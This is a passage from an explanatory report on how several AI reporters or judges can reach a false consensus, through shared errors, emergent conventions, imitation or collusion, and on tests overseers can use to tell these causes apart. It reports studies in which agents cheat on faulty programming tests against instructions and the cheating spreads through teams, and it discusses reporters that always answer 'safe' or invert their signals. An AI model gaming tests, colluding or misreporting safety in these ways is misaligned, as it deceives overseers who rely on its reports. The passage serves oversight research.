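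Voting can also fail when one of the models answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed on a question usually chose the same wrong option.

### Conventions that form without a plan

Models that gain by matching each other's answers can settle on a convention without anyone proposing it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of a model play a naming game, usually in groups of 24. In each encounter, two agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered only its last five encounters, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.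 For three of the four models tested, groups agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

Once everyone uses the same letter, no agent gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. It isn't a false consensus, because a letter is neither true nor false and no agent had to ignore evidence to adopt it. The experiment shows that language models can reach such an equilibrium using only local rewards.

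Ashery and colleagues then limited the game to two letters, started each group in full agreement on one of them, and added committed agents that always used the other. The number needed to convert the group depended on the model and on the letter:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the stronger letter | Needed to overturn the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
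| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The payoffs do not explain these differences. Matching earns the same payoff on either letter, so an agent that knew the whole group's behaviour should switch only when more than half of its partners had. Short memories let smaller minorities succeed, because an agent that happens to meet several committed agents in a row remembers little else. The rest comes from the models' own tendencies. After two failed encounters, for example, Llama-3.1 chose M 85% of the time, but in the same situation with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. All 40 of its groups settled on M, although a single agent with no memory had no significant preference for either letter.

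This asymmetry matters for inverted reporting. The two words are interchangeable in theory, but a language model's habits in using them could make it more likely to report honestly, or to report "safe" whatever the evidence.

Tests on small groups may not reveal which convention a large group will adopt. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used the measured response probabilities of four models to simulate groups of different sizes. In one case, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word.

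### Imitation without a reward

Models also follow one another even when they earn nothing for matching, which is a separate cause of false consensus. It differs from shared error because reporters must see one another's answers, and from an equilibrium because it doesn't depend on their rewards.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told one of 50 copies of a model what the others thought about a contested question and asked for its own view. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

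*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

where *m* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the group leans towards that opinion, β is the pull of the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning. If β is large and *h* small, the group can remain on either side for a long time. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds, which converted the group to the opinion it normally rejected. The group kept that opinion after the 35 had left.

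Models also abandon correct answers to factual questions. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 open-weight models answered questions alone and then saw a unanimous group give a wrong answer. On average, they gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions they answered in their own words. Instructions to resist the group made them reject correct peers as well.

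Deferring to others can be reasonable for an individual reporter but make the group less accurate. A reporter that has seen "unsafe", and knows that two colleagues independently saw "safe", should think there is an 80% chance that the plan is safe. Suppose eleven such reporters answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. Once one answer leads by two, everyone after that copies it instead of reporting their own signal. The majority is right about 94% of the time, compared with 98.8% if all eleven had answered separately.

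Imitation can spread misconduct as well as mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to pass the faulty test. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

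Cheating still spread after it was rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked any submission as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A warning from an honest agent helped much more before a cheat was accepted than after. Despite the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

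Most of these experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents working alone rarely cheated, but this also depended on what they knew. When Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated.

Cheating on these tasks resembles false reporting because the agent satisfies a fixed rule instead of doing what the overseer wants, but the incentives differ. A cheat passed the check whatever the other agents did, so an agent that cared only about passing would also have cheated alone. A reporter rewarded for matching has reason to say "safe" only if it expects others to say it. A teammate's cheat also gave other agents working code, which is help a reporter doesn't need, since saying "safe" takes no skill. Vaid's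 results are therefore strong evidence that one agent's behavior can change what another treats as permissible, but weaker evidence about how reporters would respond to a reward for agreement.

### Telling the causes apart

The first test is to ask each reporter the same question alone, with no reward for matching. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison, sampling a model's answers many times before and after it sees what others said. An error that persists in isolation looks like a shared error. But a reporter that learned to answer "safe" from training that rewarded agreement may keep doing so alone and without the reward. The overseer should also question a copy of the model saved before that training. If the copy makes the same mistake, the reporter inherited it, and if not, the training is the likely source.

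Other changes separate the causes further:

| Change | Shared error | Equilibrium | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop paying for agreement | Error remains | Error fades as reporters relearn | Error remains |
| Hide the reporters' answers from one another | Error remains | Error can remain | Error disappears from new questions |
| Give each reporter different labels for the two answers | Error remains | Error disappears if the convention concerns a label, but not if it concerns a meaning | Error remains if reporters can translate the labels |
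| Replace one reporter with a model trained differently | Newcomer may disagree and has no reason to stop | Newcomer may disagree at first, then conforms as it loses rewards | Newcomer conforms when it sees the others' answers |

Relabelling works best against conventions such as choosing the same letter for every question. Suppose the overseer decides by a private coin toss, for each reporter and plan, whether A means "safe" or "unsafe". Reporters that always answer A would then agree in meaning only half the time. Relabelling would not stop reporters from agreeing if they always mean "safe", because each would choose whichever letter has that meaning.

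Habit can hide the effect of changing a reward. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) lets pairs of agents collude for a reward, then removes the reward or wipes one agent's memory and continues the game. Its subtitle indicates that collusion can persist after either change. An error that outlasts the reward for agreement may therefore still have started as an equilibrium. Testing a new group that has never had the reward avoids this problem. A fresh start also made a large difference in Vaid's study. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem. When a new agent took over with the first one's notes, only 39% did, close to the 32% among agents with no such history.

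Collusion is harder to isolate. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes a causal criterion that collusion should stop when the agents can no longer communicate. This would detect collusion that depends on messages, but not agents that coordinate because they reason alike.

Questions with known answers show how often the consensus is false, and the pattern of errors gives a clue to the cause. Among 100 such plans, half of them unsafe, an overseer should expect all three reporters to be wrong about:

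- once if they are honest and err independently
- 6 times if they are honest and ρ is 0.6
- 20 times if they are honest and share every error
- 50 times if they always say "safe", with every mistake on an unsafe plan
- 51 times if they invert their signals

If the reporters can't recognise the test plans, a hundred plans are plenty to detect inversion or constant reporting, but they give only a rough estimate of ρ.

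### Why the remedies differ

Hiding the models' answers from each other prevents imitation and takes little effort, but the models can still make the same errors. Better incentives don't remove these shared errors either.

Using a more varied group of models can help. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight judges to six leading models, the group provided as much information as 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, so the gain in independence did not make up for the weaker judges' mistakes. On a set of safety comparisons, where the leading models were only about 68% accurate on average, the mixed group did best, at 71.3%.

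Using different models does not remove an equilibrium such as "always safe", but the models may at least start without a common convention. Flint and colleagues found that, when choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". But they, like Ashery and colleagues, simulated only groups built from a single model, so neither study shows what a mixed group would choose.

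Under the original matching reward, diversity also lowers the tipping point at which honest reporters switch to "always safe". The tipping point is 50% for identical reporters, 37% at ρ = 0.6, and 26% for independent reporters. An overseer that replaces near-copies with more varied models should therefore stop rewarding them simply for agreeing.
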